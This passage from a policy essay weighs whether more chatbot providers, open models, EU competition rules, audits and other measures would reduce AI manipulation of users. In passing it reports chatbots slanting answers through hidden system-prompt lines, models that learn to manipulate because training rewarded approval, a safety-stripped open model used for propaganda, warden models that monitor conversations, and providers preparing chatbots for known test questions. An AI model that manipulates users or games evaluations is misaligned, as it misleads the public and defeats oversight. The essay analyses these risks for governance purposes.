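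The results are more useful for comparing the persuaders, because all ten faced the same kind of target. The four open-weight models averaged 93% on opinions and 79% on votes, compared with 92% and 83% for the six closed models. Seed-OSS, among the smallest models in the report, was near the top on votes, while GPT-5.2 came last, perhaps because it was less willing rather than less able. The rankings also differ considerably between opinions and votes. So an auditor could not single out a small group of dangerous persuaders, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, are about as capable as closed ones, at least against other models.

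With more models, manipulation becomes harder to monitor, and responsibility for it becomes harder to assign. In CopyCop's case, Meta trained the model, somebody else removed its safeguards, and the network ran it and published the results. Meta and whoever altered the model can both say they didn't write the articles, and the people who did are beyond the reach of a Moldovan court. By contrast, a single company trained the chatbot that was given the secret line about job losses, wrote that line and answered the resident.

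How serious this problem is depends on how users are divided among suppliers, because an auditor needs to cover most users rather than most suppliers. Suppose there are 200 chatbots and a regulator can examine ten of them thoroughly each year. If the ten largest have 95% of the use, as is roughly the case now, the other 190 are a minor gap. If all 200 are equally popular, the regulator covers 5% of the use. The objection is therefore weak today but would become stronger as use spread more evenly, which is what pluralists want.

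Some abuses are also easy to check for across many chatbots. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan and Vekaria (2026) recorded the network traffic from controlled chats with 20 popular chatbots. They found that 17 shared information with at least one outside company, 15 passed conversation addresses or identifiers to advertising, analytics or social media services, and three sent readable pieces of the conversation to a Microsoft analytics tool. Two university researchers could inspect all 20 because the chatbots sent the evidence out in a form they could record. A slant in an answer leaves no such trace, so to detect one, an auditor has to know what the answer would have been without it, which usually requires the provider's instructions and logs.

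Having few providers doesn't guarantee good supervision, either. Grok belonged to one of the most closely watched people in the world, yet outsiders learned about its instructions mainly because the chatbot behaved strangely in public. Concentration makes it possible to hold providers to account, but someone still needs the legal power and the will to do it.

### What pluralists can say in reply

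One reply is that propagandists already have open models, and no law can recall the copies. CopyCop, for example, was using a small model that Meta released in 2024. The reply is persuasive for written propaganda. In the British experiments, a small open model with some added training did about as well as a version of GPT-4o, so another open model of similar skill would give propagandists very little that is new. The reply is weaker for abilities that are still improving quickly, such as making realistic video or running thousands of accounts unaided, because the next release could make a real difference.

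Pluralists could also give up open weights and argue only for a larger number of supervised providers. That would avoid much of the problem of access, but many smaller companies build their chatbots on open-weight models and could not afford to train their own. Only five or six large providers might remain.

A second reply is that independent models help to expose abuse. They can, because a rival without the same sponsor shows roughly what the answer would have been without the sponsorship, which is the missing term in Qiu and Mei's formula. If four chatbots describe ten mattresses evenly and a fifth is enthusiastic about one, there is reason to ask the fifth provider why. This works only if the rivals have different sponsors and somebody compares their answers. It also works better for public subjects than for private advice, because an answer that draws on a user's past conversations has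 no obvious counterpart from another model. The warden experiment suggests that a second model can help in private conversations too, if it has access to them.

Having more providers both helps and hurts efforts to catch propagandists. OpenAI confirmed in 2025 that a group it had banned was one that Anthropic had also reported, so the two companies had noticed it independently. But when a group plans with one provider's model and writes with another's, each provider sees only part of the operation, while a single provider would have seen all of it. Providers can make up for that only by sharing what they find, and a company whose model people download and run themselves has nothing to share, because their requests never reach it.

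The third and best reply is that many weak manipulators are less dangerous than one strong one. It fits McKenna's worry about a few dominant actors and what happened to the posts about data centres. The operators had ChatGPT's writing ability but no audience. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation* described the result in its headline as "basically nothing".

If a thousand persuaders each reached a thousand voters and changed the vote of one in a hundred, together they would change 10,000 votes. If each persuader chose a side independently, most of these changes would cancel out, and the result would typically move by only about 300 votes. One persuader who reached the same million people would move it by the full 10,000.

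This reply works for a public decision with two sides, such as an election, because opposing votes cancel out. It doesn't help where harm adds up from one person to the next, as it does with fraud. If the thousand persuaders are fraudsters who each take $100 from one person in a hundred, the victims lose $1 million in total, the same as they would to a single large fraudster, and the police have to find a thousand suspects instead of one. Harm also adds up with bad medical advice and with flattering chatbots that encourage people's delusions.

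It also assumes that the many manipulators are separate actors. CopyCop's 300 websites look like 300 publications, and the thousands of accounts in the Chinese operation looked like thousands of people. AI makes it easy to give each of them a different voice. A resident who reads fifteen posts against the data-centre tax, in fifteen styles, can't easily tell whether fifteen neighbours or one office wrote them.

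## Which policies would create useful diversity, and what are the alternatives?

Making it easier for new chatbot companies to enter the market may not make people harder to manipulate. The town in the data-centre example might get ten chatbots that repeat the same wrong figure, or ten quite different ones of which each resident uses only one. So it matters which kind of diversity a policy increases. Competition rules and public funding mainly add owners. Other proposals would vary the answers or show people a second answer, and some measures restrict manipulation without adding any models.

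### Adding owners

In 2026 the EU applied two sets of competition rules to AI assistants. One was ordinary antitrust law, which it applied to Meta, the owner of WhatsApp. Meta had changed the app's terms to shut out every general-purpose assistant except its own Meta AI. The European Commission, the EU's executive, opened an investigation in December 2025. Meta then offered rivals access for a fee, which the Commission thought too high for them to sustain. According to the Commission's *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (2026), Meta must give rivals free access again until the investigation ends.

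The order expires in June 2029 at the latest, and the Commission can fine Meta up to 10% of its annual revenue for disobeying it (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that some of the world's largest companies would now get a paid product for free. The Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's summary of the full decision, *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

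This order may increase exposure diversity as much as provider diversity. Assistants in a messaging app appear as contacts, so a resident who has asked Meta AI about the tax can forward the answer to a rival assistant without installing anything. It is unclear how many people will do this.

The other set of rules is the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which puts extra duties on "gatekeepers", platforms so large that other businesses depend on them to reach customers. The European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) describes a binding decision that requires Google to give rival assistants the same access to Android phones as its own Gemini. From July 2027, users will be able to wake the assistant they prefer with a spoken phrase and have it book a taxi or suggest replies in a chat app. Rivals will also be able to respond to a long press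 of the home button and run Google's on-device models, according to the Commission's page for developers. About 60% of EU users have an Android phone, and default placement seems to be one reason so many Android owners use Gemini, so the decision addresses a cause of concentration.

Google objects that giving outside apps such deep access bypasses the phone's safeguards and invites a security disaster (Siddiqui, 2026, *Rival AI assistants could soon gain full access to Android features*). Google has an obvious interest in objecting, but an assistant that can see a user's activity and act in other apps would be very useful to a fraudster. The Commission replies that its measures include safeguards and that users must consent to each kind of access. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate*, a legal analysis, compares the decision with the April 2026 draft and concludes that the Commission gave some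 control back to Google.

Equal access for rivals doesn't necessarily make a market less concentrated, because the rival that benefits may be the market leader. Suppose ChatGPT has 81% of chatbot sessions, as Graphite estimated, and Gemini has 9%. If the Android decision moved a third of Gemini's sessions to ChatGPT, the concentration index would rise from about 0.67 to 0.71. OpenAI would then have more power over the vote, even though residents could choose their assistant more freely.

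The European Commission could deal with this by making ChatGPT a gatekeeper too. In its *DMA Review*, it decided against changing the law but said it would assess whether some AI services count as "virtual assistants", a category the DMA already covers. Kirkwood (2026), in *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*, notes that many of those consulted had wanted the rules extended to AI. By June 2026 large technology companies were giving the EU user figures for their assistants, according to Crofts (2026), in *AI assistants face EU review for possible ‘gatekeeper’ designation*. The Commission has not yet designated any of these assistants a gatekeeper. ChatGPT is probably large enough, since its search function alone has 159.1 million users in the EU and the DMA's usual threshold is 45 million a month.

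Google must also start sharing anonymised search data with other search engines in January 2027, at a price set by a formula, and chatbots that search the web are eligible. This competition rule could also affect behavioural diversity. A company with better data could build a search tool that finds pages its rivals miss. But the shared data record what Google's users searched for and clicked on, so a rival that tunes its ranking on those clicks may well put the same pages at the top as Google does.

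Open-weight releases make entry cheaper because a company can start from a finished model. The EU's AI Act exempts open-source models from some of its documentation requirements unless they are among the most powerful, and the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open-weight releases. These releases increase the number of chatbots, but counting them overstates their independence when they are built on the same model. Open weights are also available to people whom no provider supervises.

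### A model with a public owner

Public funding adds model owners with different motives. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre in September 2025. They trained versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters on text in more than 1,000 languages, and published the training data and code as well as the parameters. A researcher who wonders why Apertus repeats a figure about job losses can therefore search the text it was trained on, which nobody outside OpenAI can do for ChatGPT.

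A public model doesn't need advertisers or more and more subscribers, so it can avoid an incentive that commercial providers share. But it reduces their influence only to the extent that people use it instead. If 5% of the town's chatbot use moved to a public model with no slant, the average shift in the town's opinion would fall by 5%. So public money has to pay for training the model, running it, and building an app that people want to use.

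Apertus doesn't need many users to be useful for checking commercial chatbots. A journalist could put the same hundred questions to Apertus and the commercial chatbots and look for subjects on which one of them differs from the rest. The answers from Apertus would give a rough estimate of how a chatbot responds without a sponsor. They would be a poor reference for mistakes that come from the public web, since Apertus learned from the web too.

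Governments have interests of their own, though, so a model run by a ministry would add another self-interested source of persuasion. If the town council proposed the data-centre tax and also paid for the town's chatbot, residents would have good reason to distrust the chatbot's answer about the tax. Public broadcasters face the same problem, and the better ones reduce it with secure funding and editors whom ministers can't dismiss. Apertus has some distance from the government because universities run it.

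### Varying the answers

Other proposals would change what each model writes. In *Multiplicity as an AI Governance Principle*, the legal scholar Michal Shur-Ofry (2023) argues that language models can affect how people see society even when their answers are reliable and useful. She worries that they keep giving the most popular answer to questions that have many. When she asked ChatGPT for important figures of the nineteenth century, it listed people like Lincoln, Darwin and Queen Victoria, and the television series it favoured were nearly all British or American. Such answers can narrow what users think about even if nobody intends that.

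Shur-Ofry's remedy, still a proposal, is a principle of "multiplicity", under which AI systems should show users a range of options and narratives, or at least alert them that others exist. Shur-Ofry (2025) suggests building this into the systems, which she calls multiplicity-by-design, and encouraging a varied market in which users can get "Second (AI) Opinions". In *Beyond Transparency*, she also urges Israel to adopt multiplicity as a national policy principle, partly because of the country's particular languages and cultures.

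The Hebrew University's *How AI Might Be Narrowing Our Worldview* (2025) lists a control that lets users raise a model's temperature as one of the design features. A language model gives every possible next word a probability, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Temperature, T, changes the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Suppose the next word determines whether an answer about the tax opens with jobs, revenue or water use, and the probabilities at T = 1 are 80%, 15% and 5%. At T = 2 they become 59%, 26% and 15%.

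That would bring more arguments into the town's debate, but each resident would still read one answer. Raising the temperature also makes wrong words more likely. It adds no information, so if the search tool never found the town's cost estimate, the model won't produce it at any temperature. Shur-Ofry also suggests a notice that different answers exist, which resembles the sponsorship labels that did little for shoppers in the bookshop experiment.

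*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) is more precise about what a varied model would do. It distinguishes three aims, and a model would give the resident very different answers under each.

An "Overton pluralistic" model presents all the reasonable answers in one reply. (The Overton window is the range of views a society treats as acceptable.) If the resident asked about the data-centre tax, it would set out the arguments about jobs, revenue and water, and say who tends to find each convincing. A "steerable" model answers from a particular outlook on request, so the resident could ask how a trade unionist or a small-business owner would see the tax. A "distributional" model expresses each view as often as people in a given population hold it. If 60% of the town opposed the tax and 40% supported it, the model would argue against the tax in 60% of its answers and for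 it in 40%.

An Overton model is the most useful of the three against manipulation, because each answer includes the argument a user would otherwise miss. Even someone who uses a single chatbot can then check one side against the other. A distributional model dilutes manipulation across the town, which hears both sides in proportion, but each resident may hear only one. A steerable model lets users choose the outlook, and they may only ever ask for the one they already have.

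Sorensen and colleagues also found signs that ordinary post-training works against the distributional aim. After post-training, the models they compared matched the spread of human answers to survey questions less closely than before, so developers who want this kind of variety would have to train for it.

An Overton answer relies on the provider to decide which views are reasonable. A company that owned data centres could leave out the argument about water and still present a wide range of opinions. Or it could include every argument but describe the case for the tax as flatly as the bookshop chatbots described rival books. A balanced format makes crude slanting harder, but it may also make people less suspicious of subtle slanting. So a model that presents many views can't replace a competing model with a different owner.

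### Bringing people a second answer

Choice screens are the best-known way to reduce the influence of defaults. When someone sets up a phone, a choice screen asks them to pick from several products instead of giving them a preinstalled one. The DMA requires these screens for browsers and search engines. The European Commission reports in its review that small alternatives such as Ecosia, Qwant and DuckDuckGo have gained users since, with significant growth for some in France and Germany. The review gives no percentages, and a tiny search engine can double its users with little effect on Google's market share.

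Asking people to choose a chatbot from a list may do little to diversify which ones they use. In a US field experiment, Allcott, Castillo, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025, *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*) required Google users to choose between search engines, which raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. They paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks, and 33% of those who accepted then preferred to keep it. So people stayed with Google more because they didn't know what the alternative was like than because switching was hard. A trial period may therefore do more than a list of names to get people to use different chatbots.

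People pick one product from a choice screen. The screen could divide the town evenly among five chatbots and still leave each resident with only one answer about the tax. It contributes to provider diversity and only occasionally increases exposure diversity.

Portable chat histories remove another reason to stay with one chatbot. OpenAI lets people download their ChatGPT conversations, and Anthropic lets new users import what another chatbot has remembered about them. If the Commission made ChatGPT a gatekeeper, the DMA would oblige OpenAI to offer continuous, free access to this kind of data. Uptake has been slow on other services. According to the Commission's review, about 40 outside developers have connected to the gatekeepers' systems for moving personal data, many of them small companies that help people collect and manage their own records.

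Data portability has a drawback that matters more for chatbots than for photographs or playlists. When someone moves a chatbot's memory of them to a chatbot from another company, the new one can immediately cater to the same tastes. People who want a second opinion on a political question would do better to ask a chatbot without giving it their history.

Someone other than the user could also provide an independent second opinion. In the model by Collina and colleagues, a person who uses one chatbot gets nearly the same protection as someone who questions several, provided they chose it using a competent comparison. Consumer associations already publish such comparisons for washing machines. A yearly test of chatbots on health, money and local politics would reach people who only ever use one. The test would need surprise questions, because a provider that knew the questions in advance could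 make its chatbot behave well on them.

The most direct help in private conversations is a second model that monitors the conversation, like the warden that roughly halved a manipulator's success in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment. An outside company needs access to the conversation to offer an independent warden, and the main provider controls that access. Reformers faced the same problem with social media several years ago.

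### What became of middleware

In November 2020 a Stanford working group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama published its *Report of the Working Group on Platform Scale*. The group thought that Facebook, Google and Twitter had too much power over political debate, whether or not they had abused it. This is close to Baker's argument about media owners. The group doubted that breaking the companies up would work and did not want the government to judge speech. It proposed "middleware", software from outside companies that would sit between a platform and its users and decide what each user sees. One person might choose a filter run by a newspaper, another a filter run by a church or a university. The platform would keep the posts and the network of friends but would no longer have sole control over the order in which posts appear.

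The legal scholar Daphne Keller liked the idea and set out its difficulties in the *Journal of Democracy* in 2021. Privacy was perhaps the hardest. To filter a person's feed, a middleware company has to read posts by that person's friends, who never agreed to share them with it. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began with that sort of access, when a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app. Revenue was uncertain too, because the platform sells the advertisements and doesn't want to share the revenue. Every middleware company that took moderation seriously would also need people who could judge posts in many languages, so ten companies might each pay for work that Facebook does once.

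Critics also doubted that many people would want middleware. Most users never change their settings, and those keenest to choose a filter may be partisans who want to see less of the other side. Fukuyama and colleagues accepted that middleware would not cure polarisation, but they thought it worthwhile to take the choice of filter away from a few companies, even if some people chose badly.

No government required the large platforms to open up in this way, and some became more closed. Block Party, a service that hid harassing messages on Twitter, suspended that product in 2023 after Twitter changed its prices for data access. Bluesky, a social network, built something like middleware. Its users can subscribe to feeds and labelling services that outsiders run, but it has a small fraction of Facebook's audience, and its users were probably already more interested in such controls.

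Later research showed that outside filters can work. In a study published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues used a browser extension, without X's help, to reorder the feeds of 1,256 of its users for ten days before the 2024 US election. People who were shown fewer hostile partisan posts warmed towards the other party by about 2 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The effect is small, but the filter worked as intended, and the obstacles to middleware now look more commercial and legal than technical.

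For chatbots, middleware might send one question to three models and show where they disagree, or comment on an answer as a warden does. Privacy would be simpler in one respect, because most of the text comes from the user, who has agreed to share it. But people tell chatbots about their illnesses and marriages, so a leak could do more damage. Raising revenue would be as hard as before, because three answers cost more to produce than one. Low demand is probably the worst problem, as it is for second opinions in general. A warden switched on by default in the phone or browser would avoid that problem, but the company that makes the phone or browser would then choose it.

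### Rules aimed at manipulation itself

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned the sale and use of AI systems that rely on subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

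The ban applies to every provider, so it can address an incentive they all share, which adding more models would not remove. It also doesn't require proof that anyone intended the harm, so a model that learned to manipulate because its training rewarded approval is not automatically exempt.

But the ban's conditions are hard to meet. The secret line about job losses may well be a deceptive technique, but a prosecutor would also have to show that it probably changed residents' decisions and that the changed vote was a significant harm. Both would be difficult, because each resident had many other reasons for their vote and half the town wanted that result. The bookshop chatbots steered many shoppers, but the only harm to each was buying a different novel. The ban is least suited to the hidden influence that pluralists fear most, which is mild for each person but large in total. It is also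 hard to tell what the ban has achieved, since a company that drops a technique because of it has no reason to say so.

Disclosing system prompts would reduce secrecy. Anthropic publishes the main prompts for its Claude apps, and xAI began to publish Grok's after the South African episode. Rivals and journalists can search a published prompt for the line about data centres. But they have to trust that the published prompt is the one in use, and it doesn't show what the model learned in post-training. In July 2025 the programmer Simon Willison found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question, but he found nothing in its system prompt that told it to.

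Auditors could examine AI services more closely. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "Very Large Online Search Engine" under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law on large online services (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that OpenAI must assess and reduce the risks of ChatGPT's search function, submit to independent audits and give outsiders access to data. Under the Act, those risks include effects on elections and public debate. The duties begin four months after designation, so nobody can yet judge the results.

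The designation covers ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational features, according to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*. An auditor might notice that ChatGPT's search favoured the trade association's study, but an instruction to stress job losses in conversation could fall outside the audit. This gap matters because the persuasion experiments suggest that much of the influence comes from conversation.

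### Who decides what is neutral?

In July 2025 US President Donald Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Truth-seeking covers historical accuracy and admitting uncertainty. Neutrality means developers may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance for agencies that December.

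The exception for visible judgements fits the definition of manipulation used here fairly well, because it leaves only hidden judgements prohibited. A company can meet that part of the order by disclosing its system prompt or similar documents, without handing over the model. If the rule worked that way, a chatbot with an openly conservative or progressive outlook would be acceptable, but one that hid its outlook would not.

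The rest is harder to apply fairly. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as its example of an ideological dogma, and many Americans would call that choice itself partisan. Because of disputes like this, Buyl and colleagues prefer having many models with different values to enforcing neutrality.

A neutrality rule could also make the models more alike. The order covers only what the government buys, but training one model for everybody may be cheaper for a company. If several large providers then adjust their answers to satisfy the same officials, their biases will more often match and cancel out less. A government that wanted to influence opinion could use a purchasing rule to reach all these providers at once.

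Floridi's alternatives to competition are privacy, accountability and education. Privacy law makes it harder to tailor messages to each user. Judging by the British experiments, this would do little against political persuasion, but it could do more against flattery and salesmanship, where the user's tastes matter.

Accountability means that whoever deploys an AI to persuade people is responsible for the result. In 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive that would have helped victims of AI systems prove their case in court. The EU's revised product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They concern injuries, damaged property and lost data, so a voter misled by a chatbot can't sue under them.

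Education is the cheapest of the three to start and perhaps the least certain to work. Shur-Ofry wants people to understand why chatbots drift towards mainstream answers, so that they ask follow-up questions and compare answers. This could build the habit of seeking a second opinion, which competition rules do not. It is less likely to help them recognise a false claim, since participants in the persuasion experiments hardly noticed which speakers were inaccurate.

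### An assistant that asks questions

In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, the Oxford philosopher Philipp Koralus (2025) proposes changing the purpose of AI assistants. He argues that modern life presents more decisions than people can handle, so those who refuse AI's help may become ineffective. But accepting it may leave them living by priorities that somebody else has set, which he calls "autocomplete for life".

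One alternative is to let well-meaning experts steer the assistants. Governments already use "nudges", which change how options are presented without removing any, as when an employer enrols all its staff in a pension unless they opt out. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends nudges partly by arguing that every choice has to be presented in some way, and has suggested that AI could tailor them to each person. Koralus replies that a designed arrangement differs from an unplanned one, just as a planned town differs from one that grew street by street.

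His main objection is that a central assistant gives its users fewer chances to discover that its picture of the world is wrong, because everyone's decisions rely on that same picture. Science and markets correct mistakes because many people try different things and respond to the results. Tailoring also makes accountability harder. Everyone can see and argue about a warning label on sugary drinks, but if each person gets a different private nudge, the public has no shared policy to discuss. Central criteria also give outsiders a single target to exploit, and Koralus notes that models trained on the same data create a similar weakness even without a central controller.

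Koralus wants assistants to work like a good philosophy tutor rather than steer people. The tutor has opinions, but her job is to make sure the student has faced the important questions and reached a view that survives them. Koralus calls this "erotetic equilibrium", from the Greek word for questioning. A judgement is in equilibrium if a person would still hold it after considering any of an appropriate range of questions. In his example, a hurried customer would normally order fish from a good restaurant nearby, but the delivery app displays what is most popular today, and the customer orders that for fear of missing out. The message was true and removed no option, but it undermined the customer's judgement because popularity isn't a reason the customer would stand by on reflection.

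This test works better than a test of accuracy for the secret line about job losses. The point about jobs may be correct, but if the resident would stop opposing the tax after hearing the town's cost estimate, the chatbot has not helped the resident reach a stable view, whereas a tutor would have asked what the tax pays for.

Koralus thinks good questioning must be combined with changes in ownership. He wants users to control how their assistants are set up and to have privacy strong enough to protect thought as well as speech. He also wants a marketplace in which assistants and collections of questions compete. Communities would develop their own sets of important questions, and users would choose which to adopt. His proposal is thus partly a version of pluralism, with diversity among the questions as well as the answers.

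Koralus's proposal for an assistant that asks questions has not had a large test, and its weak point is the choice of questions. "Have you thought about the people who would lose their jobs?" can steer a resident as effectively as a statement. Koralus concedes that a sophist can look like a philosopher, so he requires that the assistant be seeking the truth, but users can't check this any more easily than they can check a system prompt. People also might not choose such an assistant. Someone who wants a quick answer may find a tutor tiresome, and training on approval ratings would soon lead the assistant to ask fewer questions.

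### Which measure addresses which failure?

The failures in the table are concentration (there are too few owners), likeness (models resemble one another), single use (people consult only one model) and shared incentives (every provider has reasons to manipulate).

| Measure | Failure it mainly addresses | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Free access to WhatsApp for rival assistants | Concentration, single use | Temporary, and large rivals benefit too |
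| Equal access to Android | Concentration | Could strengthen ChatGPT |
| Sharing of Google's search data | Concentration, perhaps likeness | Rivals may copy Google's ranking |
| Open-weight releases | Concentration | Adapted models share their gaps, and nobody supervises private use |
| Public models such as Apertus | Concentration, shared incentives | Little dilution without many users |
| Multiplicity | Likeness | Varies the answers without adding missing facts |
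| Overton pluralistic models | Likeness, single use | The provider decides which views are reasonable |
| Choice screens | Concentration | People still pick one product |
| Portable chat histories | Concentration | The new chatbot inherits the user's known tastes |
| Independent tests of chatbots | Single use | Providers can prepare for known questions |
| Middleware and wardens | Single use | Access, cost and low demand |
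| Ban on harmful manipulation | Shared incentives | Hard to prove when the harm to each person is small |
| Published system prompts | Shared incentives, where they lead to hidden instructions | Don't reveal the effects of post-training |
| Outside audits | Shared incentives | The EU's audits of ChatGPT cover search, not conversation |
| Neutrality rules | Concentration, by limiting what a dominant owner can do | May increase likeness |
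| Privacy law | Shared incentives | Tailoring adds little to political persuasion |
| Legal accountability | Shared incentives | Current liability rules don't cover misled voters |
| Education | Single use | Uncertain effect |
| Koralus's questioning assistants | Single use, shared incentives | Whoever picks the questions can steer the user |
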